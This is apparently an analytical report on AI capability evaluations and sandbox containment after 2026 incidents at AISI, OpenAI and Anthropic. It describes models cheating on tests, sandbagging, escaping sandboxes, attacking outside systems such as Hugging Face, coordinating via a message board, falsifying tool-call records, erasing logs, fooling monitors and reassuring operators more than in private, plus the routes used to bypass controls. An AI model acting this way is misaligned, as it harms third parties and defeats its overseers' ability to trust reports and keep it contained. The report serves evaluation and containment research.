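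A better method is to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to o3, an older OpenAI model. As long as the grader rewards proper work, a model aiming to please the grader behaves the same as one aiming to do the task properly. The researchers therefore trained versions of o3 on synthetic documents that gave them new beliefs about what the grader rewards, and created cases where those beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then counted how often the models did what they believed the grader rewarded and how often they did what users or developers wanted.

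Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, says in its list of work, *All Science Papers*, that the model often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. The study used unfinished versions of o3 without safety training, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a released model. But it shows why good behaviour under a grader is ambiguous evidence. The model may behave well to satisfy the grader, and most of what it does after release won't be graded.

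Anthropic's questioning of Mythos 5 may show the same thing. Anthropic stopped the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% when told that its answer was a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider the difference large, but it suggests that the model gives its operators a more reassuring account of its actions than it gives in private.

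Recognising a test can distort a capability score as well. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones. Cheating raised the score in that test, but a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities could just as well sandbag and lower its score.

### Anthropic's rebuilt incidents

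After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them. An AI auditor set up the simulated environment and wrote the messages from the people in it. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted the share of 150 runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting harmful code, or breaking into someone else's system. Another scenario used ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

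| Model | Severely harmful action, capture-the-flag scenario | Attempt to leave the sandbox, programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, one of the newer models, never tried to leave its sandbox but did something severely harmful in a third of the capture-the-flag runs. A developer who had run only the programming tasks would have given it a perfect score. Anthropic points out that the absolute rates are probably too high because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

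In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had expressed the belief that some or all of its surroundings were fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The model behaved worse because it correctly thought nobody could get hurt, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. Nobody can tell from the 82% alone how much is due to a reckless model and how much to an unconvincing simulation.

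Anthropic's other experiments suggest that Mythos 5, at least, will do harm even when it thinks the harm may be real. Researchers replayed the original transcript from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the harmful package, and added signs that the internet it could reach was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without those signs.

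The model stopped taking that route only when it was told outright that the machine was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of the replays. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came right before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

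Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the transcript on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the actual run, the model had clearly said this in about 1% of its actions. A tester therefore can't correct a behaviour score for awareness just by looking up the model's stated beliefs, because those statements changed a great deal with the context, while its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

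Claude Opus 4.7 already treated its target as a real company, and further proof made almost no difference. The model acted against the site in 69% of replays before the proof was added and 67% after. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. A test that varied only how real the setting looked would have missed these two effects.

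Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic tested two versions for misbehaviour, one trained with some early exercises in respecting boundaries and one trained without them. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. None of the tests had combined a hacking exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution, so a respectable score didn't show how the model would behave in that situation.

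### A worked example

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 hacking tasks and will not release it if it can do 50 or more. The model passes 60 and fails 40. Reviewers read the transcripts and find that 15 of the passes used an unintended route and that 10 of the failures look deliberate.

The model has properly demonstrated the skill on 45 tasks. It might also be able to do some of the 15 tasks on which it cheated and some of the 10 that it seems to have failed on purpose. If x is the number of cheated tasks that it could have done properly and y is the number of suspicious failures that it could have passed, its true score is

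S = 45 + x + y, where x is between 0 and 15 and y is between 0 and 10.

The true score is therefore somewhere between 45 and 70, and the danger line at 50 falls inside that range. It takes only 5 of the 25 doubtful tasks to put the model over the line. The usual ways of reporting a single number hide this, and they give opposite answers:

| How the tester counts | Calculation | Score | Decision |
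|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass counts | 60 of 100 | 60% | Withhold |
| Cheated passes count as failures | 45 of 100 | 45% | Release |
| Cheated passes left out | 45 of 85 | 53% | Withhold |
| Every doubtful task counts as a success | 70 of 100 | 70% | Withhold |

The developer could close the shortcuts and rerun the 15 tasks on which the model cheated. If the model now solves five of them, that settles the question and the developer withholds the model. If it solves none but appears to have tried, the range narrows to 45 to 55, which still includes the line. The remaining doubt is then entirely about the 10 suspicious failures, and the model may just fail those tasks the same way if they are rerun.

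All this assumes that the reviewers sorted the runs correctly. If they missed g cheats among the 45 clean passes and h deliberate failures among the 30 ordinary-looking ones, the range widens to between 45 − g and 70 + h. A careful reviewer can reduce g by checking whether the route taken in each pass really works, but h is much harder to reduce. If the danger line were at 80, the developer would need to be confident that fewer than 10 of the 30 ordinary-looking failures were deliberate, and a deliberate failure may contain no evidence that it was deliberate.

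Success is better evidence of a model's ability than failure. If a model breaks into a well-defended test server by the intended route, it has the skill to do so, whatever it believed about the test and however badly it did on everything else. That result sets a lower bound on its ability. A failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the model may have had the skill but lacked the time, a working target or the inclination. The failure supports releasing the model only if lack of skill caused it.

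### What could restore the upper bound?

The most common answer is stronger elicitation, with larger budgets, better tools and more attempts. This works well when failures have innocent causes. If a model fails because it ran out of time, more time will show what it can do, and if performance stops improving as the budget grows, the tester has some reason to think the model is near its limit. But the extra effort directly produces more demonstrated successes, so it raises the lower bound on the model's ability. A plateau is weak evidence of a limit if the model might be choosing to stop there.

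In the ExploitGym tests, OpenAI gave agents a range of reasoning budgets, some far larger than its products allow. It found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Raising the budget to get a better upper bound may therefore also produce more doubtful passes and put outsiders at greater risk.

Testers can also estimate the upper bound from evidence outside the test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR fell back on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it aggressively extrapolated its time-horizon measurements six months ahead and judged that further development would pose low risk if the trend held. This is sensible, and it doesn't depend on the model's effort in any single run. But the trend is based on test scores, so it would be too low if many earlier models had also held back. METR also says it cannot rule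 out a sudden break in the trend, which is when a developer would most need the upper bound.

Inspecting a model's internals is the most direct response to sandbagging, because in principle it could reveal an ability or intention that the model never shows. The tools for this are not yet reliable. Anthropic used one that translates a model's internal activity into plain English paragraphs. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description contained a signal that they were real. This may reflect a hidden doubt, but the tool can make things up, and Anthropic considers its internal evidence only weakly suggestive. Anthropic also found descriptions of the model "building a justification for continuing", but says these may only describe the text the model was writing.

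Results like these can give a tester reason to distrust a score, but not yet reason to trust one. To treat a score as an upper bound on a model's ability, the tester would need a tool that finds nothing suspicious, and would need to know how often that tool misses hidden abilities. Testers could measure this by training models to hide a known ability and counting how often the tool detects it. Even if the tool did well, they could be confident in it only for hidden abilities similar to those in the trial.

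Anthropic rebuilt a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. If no model had attacked, the scenario might simply have been too crude to elicit an attack. Because the scenario can detect at least one kind of model that would attack, the production models' results are stronger evidence that they wouldn't. The results still don't rule out a model that would attack only in a more convincing setting.

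Making tests resemble real use helps most in measuring behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The lower rate is a better guide to what ordinary customers will see, but it doesn't show what the same model will do in OpenAI's own research environment, where the attack took place. Anyone reporting a behaviour score therefore needs to state the setting it applies to.

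A realistic capability test can give a model less reason to fail deliberately, because the model may not suspect it is being tested. But a model might also hold back in real use, and a realistic test would then reproduce that low performance. Realism is also hard to achieve. Anthropic concedes that messages written by an AI auditor can reveal that a scenario is simulated. The surest way to make a hacking test look real is to connect it to real systems, but the incidents of 2026 showed that this can harm the people who run those systems.

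## How can a test be built for a model that may be stronger than its enclosure?

AISI's main lesson from its July incident was that containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries. It repeated this in October, writing that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI, 2026). A tester who accepts this has to plan for a model that looks for a way out and may be able to find one. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built. This makes it harder to trust an enclosure that has only held weaker models, though it doesn't show that either model could get out of a good sandbox, since a range is meant to be beatable.

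Singh and colleagues define an AI sandbox as a controlled environment for testing AI under bounded risk, with ways to isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and keep evidence. They write it as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R), which makes it possible to examine such a test part by part. In AISI's July test, the system under test (U) was the agent, and its environment (E) was the simulated networks. The inputs that the experimenter controls (C) included the prompt. The boundary (B) enclosed the agent's machine but left the whole internet within reach. AISI relied on its general security monitoring (M), and staff intervened (I) by shutting the machines down. The evidence (A) was mainly the transcripts. The residual risk (R) is whatever can still cross the boundary despite the controls. Most of the repairs since July have been to the boundary, the monitoring and the means of intervening.

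### Fewer ways out

The simplest measure is to give agents no network access unless someone has justified it. AISI had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except cyber ranges, which had open access. It now requires a justification each time. Anthropic asks outside testers to allow only one outside connection, to the interface through which the model runs, and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. That check would have caught the open connection in Irregular's tests.

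It might not have helped OpenAI, whose test machines had no direct internet connection but could reach a package service that did. OpenAI now also bars high-risk work from "transitive" access, meaning access through another machine. This rule is harder to verify because the tester has to trace what every reachable machine can reach.

Stronger isolation of each run limits what an agent can do after it breaks something. A container shares the core of its operating system with the host computer, while a virtual machine runs its own, so an agent in a virtual machine has more to get through. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their test sandbox. AISI's agents never tried to break out of theirs, and had no need to, since they could already go online. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) treats tool, host and network isolation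 separately, and the July test isolated the host much better than the network.

Giving each run its own credentials stops it from acting under a shared identity and makes its actions easier to trace. But runs that can write to the same place can still communicate, as OpenAI's agents did after losing their shared login. Anthropic also wants the keys to the model's interface kept outside the test environment so that the agent can't read them. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

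### Stopping a run in time

The tests that went wrong had no purpose-built monitor that could intervene during a run. Anthropic has since built a classifier that looks for aggressive probing of the test environment, escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI's new procedure relies more on people. Its monitors examine the model's reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. So even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent could continue for up to an hour after the activity is detected. That is much faster than the nine days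 OpenAI took to link the Hugging Face break-in to its agents, but an agent can publish a harmful package in seconds.

The new rule about doubt may matter more than the speed. It would have required the staff who let an ExploitGym run continue after the June 27 alarm, which was real, to show that the alarm was false.

Most permitted actions in a hacking test are themselves attacks, so Anthropic asks testers to tell the monitor the scope of the exercise. It also asks them to have the monitor watch network activity as well as the model's reasoning and actions. The network record is useful because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Mythos 5's claims that its surroundings were simulated misled one monitor, but they would not have changed a list of the addresses the model had contacted. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new, their limits are poorly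 understood, and some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

A monitor that can end runs also affects the score. Suppose a model can solve half its tasks and the monitor wrongly ends 5% of runs at random. If the tester counts those runs as failures, the score falls from 50% to 47.5%, which could put a dangerous model just below the threshold for being classed as dangerous. The tester should report interrupted runs separately.

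### Solvable tasks and explicit rules

Agents that can't solve a task by the intended route often look for another, so Anthropic asks testers to confirm beforehand that each task is solvable in principle. AISI has promised similar checks. The most convincing check is for a person or a script to complete the task by the intended route. A correct answer from a model isn't enough, since the model may have cheated. A task that no model has solved may still be solvable but very hard, so the 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved aren't necessarily impossible. Dropping them all would remove a major reason for agents to look for unintended routes, but it could also remove the tasks that best distinguish a very strong model from a strong one.

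A task can also become impossible during a run, as happened in two of Anthropic's incidents, so the tester has to keep checking that the target is available and give the agent a working way to stop if it isn't.

Anthropic wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access." An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open. In Irregular's tests, the claim that the models had no internet access was false, and it gave them a reason to think that the real internet was a simulation.

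Even a clear instruction works only if the model follows it, so by AISI's principle, containment can't depend on it. The Australian guidance likewise cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A written scope still helps the monitor and later investigators, who need to know which actions were forbidden.

### Attacking the enclosure first

Before a test begins, Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model test the enclosure. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, there is no internet connection, and ideally the exercise runs inside a second sandbox. It makes sense to use the model that is about to be tested, because a weaker model might miss a flaw that this one would find later.

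Showing that escapes are rare takes many failed escape attempts. To be 95% confident that the escape rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 independent attempts that all failed, and even those would be misleading if the model held back. A formal proof that the boundary holds would avoid this problem but is much harder to get.

Enclosures also change after someone has tested them. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap, so it wants AI agents to attack its environments continuously. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox, but it did find misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

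AISI was already doing this kind of work before its incident. In March 2026 it published SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of containers. In April it reported that an agent in a sandbox on its own platform had inferred the institute's name, the identity of one human operator and a timeline of some of its research, despite initial countermeasures. In early July it described using leading models to search the platform for misconfigurations. This work was unlikely to prevent the incident later that month, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Someone still has to decide whether an enclosure's design is safe for the model, because attacking the enclosure only shows whether it works as designed.

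### What is in force

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI's October 1 update, reports that it has made all three, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute describes this as a first phase, and at the time of the update it was resuming most but not all of its evaluations.

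OpenAI's measures are harder to sort into operating and unfinished, because its technical report lists them under the heading "Changes made" but describes many as work in progress, such as tools the company "is developing". The table separates the measures each organisation described as operating from those it described as unfinished.

| | In force | Unfinished or promised |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, October 1 | Tighter internet controls; live monitoring; revised evaluation design | Later phases of the security work; some evaluations not yet resumed |
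| OpenAI, technical report | Virtual machines for high-risk work; no direct or transitive internet for that work; monitoring of frontier models' reasoning in training and evaluations; round-the-clock paging | Isolating or replacing the remaining shared services; monitoring all work in which models use tools; continuous automated attacks; a company-wide way to halt evaluations; rules on who decides in an incident |
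| Anthropic, August 31 | Classifier that blocks actions; stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests; conditions for outside testers | Fixing the misconfigurations it found; reviewing training environments that are still paused; stopping staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections |

Anthropic's conditions apply to every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards, and it has resumed outside hacking tests under them. OpenAI promised on August 4 to review its approach to outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access and what should cause a run to stop. Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment.

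These are the organisations' own accounts of their repairs, and one of the repaired systems has already failed. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *OpenAI AI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions via DNS* that, about a month after publishing its plan, OpenAI paused tool-using work with its most capable models because an agent had got past internet restrictions. The agent had found an unintended route through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Like the package service that became a way out in July, DNS is something computers routinely depend on.

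### Why three layers may be worth one

All three organisations now want several layers of protection, so that one failure isn't enough to let a model out. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose an enclosure has three controls, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

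Now suppose that there is also a weakness that defeats all three at once, and that it is present 0.1% of the time. The chance of a joint failure becomes

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

The shared weakness makes joint failure a thousand times more likely, even though it occurs only a tenth as often as the failure of any single control. Engineers call a joint failure of this kind a common-cause failure. Adding a fourth control of the same quality would barely reduce the risk if the shared weakness defeated that one too. Halving the chance of the shared weakness would cut the total risk almost in half.

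OpenAI's package service, Artifactory, was a weakness of this kind because it undermined both the separation between runs and the block on internet access. On July 9, an agent that had gained control of its virtual machine tried to get online. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

The percentages above are illustrative and are calculated as if controls failed by accident. But an agent looks for weaknesses, so a control that fails 1% of the time against one model may fail far more often against a better one. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found, so once one had discovered a way out, others could use it. A weakness in a shared service may be unlikely, but if there is one, it is present in every run of the test, and thousands of agents may be exposed to it at once.

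OpenAI's plan puts one layer of network isolation at the sandbox and an independent one at the surrounding cluster. It also adds controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. A diagram may not show whether the layers are really independent. Two firewalls managed from the same administrator account can both fail if an agent takes over that account. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its blind spots.

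### Realism against containment

The main argument for realistic tests is that an offline test may underestimate a model, which can do more harm than a model that escapes during a test, because the developer may then release the underestimated model to millions of people. Leaving safeguards on during a test can also hide what a model can do. OpenAI found that its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so a test with the filters on would largely have measured the filters. Pausing tests is also risky. AISI went about two months without its highest-risk hacking tests while developers continued to release models.

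But the agents used other people's systems and time without permission. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Internet access also makes a test less realistic in one respect. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face looking for material about their tasks, while a real attacker has no answer key to look up. A higher score with internet access may therefore come from better hacking or from cheating.

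The conflict over safeguards is easier to resolve than the one over the internet. A tester can leave the ordinary cyber classifiers off and use a filter that blocks only actions outside the permitted scope. The model is then free to attack its assigned target as hard as it can. Anthropic's new classifier works roughly this way. OpenAI's auto-review tool uses a second model to check actions that need special permission before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs that OpenAI tried it on.

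Testers have several options between full internet access and none. AISI had granted access mainly so that agents could download tools, and a tester can supply many of those from a fixed, offline copy of a software library. A service that fetches web pages for the agent offers more, but it has to be read-only. In May, some of OpenAI's agents reached the internet through such a service, found six exposed Hugging Face logins and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI's plan still allows high-risk work to use a cached service where a specific workflow needs it.

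Testers can also simulate the parts of the internet that an attacker would use, such as a code-sharing site with invented maintainers. Singh and colleagues list five overlapping types of sandbox: simulations, digital twins (virtual copies linked to a real system), security sandboxes such as cyber ranges, agent-based sandboxes, and regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises a limited experiment. A hacking test with a simulated internet combines several types. A regulatory sandbox alone would provide permission and oversight but no technical barrier.

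Simulations can reveal the behaviour that caused trouble in July. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant harmful code in software that others use, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI learned this without a real volunteer having to fend off the agent. But Singh and colleagues point out that a simulator can't establish what would happen in the real world without evidence that its results carry over. This limitation is serious because models may behave worse when they think nothing is real.

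Testers can also grant access in stages. They could start offline, then add a fixed software library, then simulated services, then read-only access to the real web, and open access only at the end, if at all. Anthropic already sets a condition for tests of unreleased models that need the internet. It works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

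Starting offline makes sense because a success is good evidence of ability in any setting. Suppose the danger line is 50 tasks out of 100. If the model properly solves 55 offline, the developer can act on that result without connecting the model to anything. If it solves 30, the tester can move to the next stage and see how much the added access helps. Only the models that did worst without the open internet will then reach it, so they should be less dangerous to connect, unless they did badly on purpose.

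## Can anyone show that containment held?

After a test, the tester can usually say only that nobody found a case where the model got out, which doesn't prove that it stayed contained. Claude Opus 4.6 took over a stranger's machine in a January run, but Anthropic had found nothing wrong with that run before August 2026 and left it off its July 30 list of incidents.

A tester can try to close this gap by examining the records afterwards, but that is only as reliable as the records and whoever reads them. The tester can also try to prove beforehand that the boundary will hold, but the proof depends on assumptions about every layer beneath the boundary.

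### Searching old transcripts

Before July, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, which is a poor way to find rare events. When it later reviewed 141,006 runs, it found break-ins in six. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance.

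In July, Anthropic tried to review every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because it wanted to disclose quickly and there were far too many for people to read. The search missed the January run because of a mistake in choosing which transcripts to read, so a more careful reader would not have found it either.

According to its September assessment, Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

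This is good evidence that few incidents like those four remain. It is weaker evidence about other kinds, because Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. The first stage might have missed a breach that left no public address in the transcript. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their first message board on an internal service. The phrase "no others of similar severity" also does not rule out milder cases. The 481 million include training runs, logs from helper agents and many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, so dividing the known breaches by that number would make hacking tests look much safer than they are.

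A monitor that reads transcripts can also make mistakes. Anthropic uses one to look for sabotage and serious recklessness in stored transcripts, but Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled it, and it would probably have missed that run. It would have caught the Opus 4.7 run, where it flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack. It would also have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm and wrote about it. If that model had done the same things without comment, the monitor would likely have missed two of the three incidents Anthropic tried it on.

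Even people studying a known incident closely can misread the record. A day after publishing its assessment, Anthropic corrected a statement that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The model had tried to get into several but got into only one.

### What a clean record would prove

Even if a review finds no breaches, the breach rate could be above zero, but the number of clean runs sets an upper limit on it. If each run has probability p of containing a breach, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of finding no breaches would be below 5%.

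(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that reviewers catch every breach. If they catch only a fraction r, the chance that a run contains a breach they catch is p × r. A clean review limits that product to about 3/n, so it limits the breach rate p to about 3/(nr).

The table applies this to 122 runs, the size of AISI's July test, and to 141,006, the size of Anthropic's first review. The test and the review both found breaches, so the table shows the limits that a clean result would have supported.

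| Share of breaches that reviewers catch | Upper bound, 122 runs | Upper bound, 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.5% | 1 in 47,000 |
| Half | 4.9% | 1 in 23,500 |
| One in ten | 25% | 1 in 4,700 |
| One in a hundred | No limit | 1 in 470 |

Even if reviewers missed nothing, 122 clean runs could not rule out a breach rate of 1 in 41. If the larger review had found no breaches, it would support a much lower limit, but a developer that runs 141,006 tests once will probably run as many again. A rate of 3/n means an average of three breaches in the next n runs, however large n is. Anthropic found break-ins in six runs, so the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 12/n, or 1 in 12,000, again assuming that reviewers missed nothing.

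Nobody knows r for either review. A tester could estimate it by planting transcripts of known breaches among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers find. If they found all 30 planted transcripts, then by the rule of three they would be missing at most about 10%. That figure would hold only for breaches resembling the planted ones, and only for transcripts that reached the reviewers.

The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which is false when agents communicate, as they did in AISI's test. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, could count as one breach or as 700. A clean record is also weaker evidence of containment when agents communicate, because thousands of runs may share a flaw that no agent exploits until one finds it and tells the others.

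Runs that share a configuration can also be linked, even without communication. Suppose the 141,006 runs came in batches of 1,000, and containment either held for every run in a batch or failed for all of them. There would be only 141 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 3/141, or about 2%, instead of 1 in 47,000. The real runs were not linked that tightly, but four of the six break-ins came from the same task and hit the same company.

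This kind of statistics is least reliable when a model can alter its own record. The formula treats r as one fixed number, as if reviewers were equally likely to catch any breach. But an agent that takes over the logging machine can hide what it did, so r may be close to zero for the worst breaches and close to one for clumsy ones. More runs don't fix this, because reviewers could miss the same kind of breach every time.

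### Records that agents could change

OpenAI's agents altered some of their records to try to get past the transcript check they expected from the scorer. METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96, or about 7%. In these cases, the transcript shows the agent giving one command while the machine ran another. In one example, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead.

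All the falsified calls that METR found were small, obvious trials like that one. METR looked for subtler falsification and for agents using the method to achieve something larger, and found neither. The preparations remained visible in the transcripts. But the search missed some falsified calls that METR knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that started the message board. METR therefore expects the true share to be somewhat above 7%.

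The agents' aims made the investigation easier. As far as METR could tell from the agents' reasoning, they wanted to fool an automated scorer and gave no thought to human investigators. They also seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, so they often wrote down exactly what they were trying to fake. Investigators can't expect an agent that is hiding from them to do the same.

Some agents that had already seen their flag tried to erase the evidence by editing or deleting the logs inside their own containers. They correctly concluded that these were not the master copy. Others tried to force their containers to reset, which would have wiped the recent part of the transcript. METR saw no attempt to delete the evidence succeed up to July 13, the end of the period it investigated.

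METR could not rule out later changes to the message board. Agents had administrator access to the cluster that hosted it by July 19, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the board in any way that mattered, partly because they had little reason to. It also argues that tampering and then erasing the traces would be a big step up from small trials, so investigators should have seen some intermediate attempts. This argument is reasonable for the days METR studied but weaker for July 13 to 19, when the agents were gaining more control and METR had no transcripts.

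To estimate how complete its records were, METR drew 100 messages at random from the main board and tried to trace each one to the action in its transcripts that had produced it. It concluded that agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Many of their transcripts had gaps, often because a container had reset, so METR believes its transcripts include a little over 90% of the activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger conclusion. Even if METR had traced every message in the sample, up to 3% of the board's messages could still be untraceable by the rule of three, or about 1,900 of the roughly 63,000 that were not files.

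Another limitation was that METR could sample only messages still on the main board. Even a larger sample would have missed any message that an agent had deleted or sent through another service. Tracing shows how well two sets of records match, but it can't reveal anything missing from both.

METR used AI agents for most of the reading. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. These readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, but METR describes the readers as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the reader's account did not make clear that the change was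 malicious. METR noticed no outright lies but isn't confident that it would have noticed them.

People could not have read that much material in the six days METR spent at OpenAI, so without AI help the investigation would have been far smaller. METR's account of what the agents did is still strong, because thousands of messages and transcripts support it and METR's staff checked many of the key passages themselves. Its statements about what the agents did not do are less certain, since a careless reader could miss an exception, and a missing transcript or falsified entry could hide one.

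### Records kept somewhere else

METR had at least one useful check from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. To fake this match, an agent would have had to alter records at two companies. That is much harder than editing one log, but it was conceivable because these agents had administrator-level control of machines at both companies.

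A tester can set up a check like this in advance. Equipment outside the sandbox would record every connection that leaves the test network and immediately send a copy to another organisation. That organisation could chain the entries by storing each one with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Anyone who later changed an old entry would have to change every fingerprint after it, and the altered record would no longer match the outside copy.

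Chaining protects an entry only after it has been recorded. If OpenAI had sent its transcripts to an outside party, a falsified tool call would have gone into the chain as a valid entry. A network record is more useful here than a transcript because it is made by a machine that the agent doesn't control. But if the agent takes over that machine, it can falsify new entries there too.

Someone also has to read the logs. The part of OpenAI's package service that agents used as their main message board held about 18.8 million entries that were not messages. From a sample, METR estimates that over 90% of these came from agents cheating on hacking tasks and less than 5% from ordinary use of the service. Anyone who had opened that part of the log during the test would have seen that something was badly wrong. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly.

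### Proving the boundary beforehand

A mathematical proof avoids the problem of sampling because it covers every case, not only the ones someone tried. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies this idea to the software that connects a model to its tools, which it calls the containment layer. The proof covers only this layer and assumes that the model may make any request the layer allows.

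They start with a fixed list of possible actions. As an example, they give PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy allows the agent to read files only inside one folder and use only approved tools, and requires it to stop after a set number of steps.

Next, they replace the model in the proof with an empty procedure that can return any action at any moment. The proof then has to work for every action the procedure might return. It doesn't matter whether the real model is honest, deceptive or far more capable than today's, because it can only choose from the same list of actions.

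The policy becomes a condition on each step, written

Π(s, a, e, s′)

where s is the state of the system before the step, a is the action the model asks for, e is the effect that the layer lets through, and s′ is the state afterwards. If the layer refuses an action, e is an event with no outside effect. The condition is therefore about what the layer does, and the model is free to ask for forbidden things.

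The proof has two parts. Moon and Varshney first show by induction that a simplified model of the layer always obeys the policy, however many steps it takes. The system starts in an acceptable state, and no step from an acceptable state can break the policy or lead to an unacceptable state. They then show that the detailed design follows the simplified model. Each step the detailed design can take has a counterpart in the simplified model, with the same action and a matching effect, and if the counterpart is safe, so is the step in the detailed design. Every step of every possible run therefore obeys the policy.

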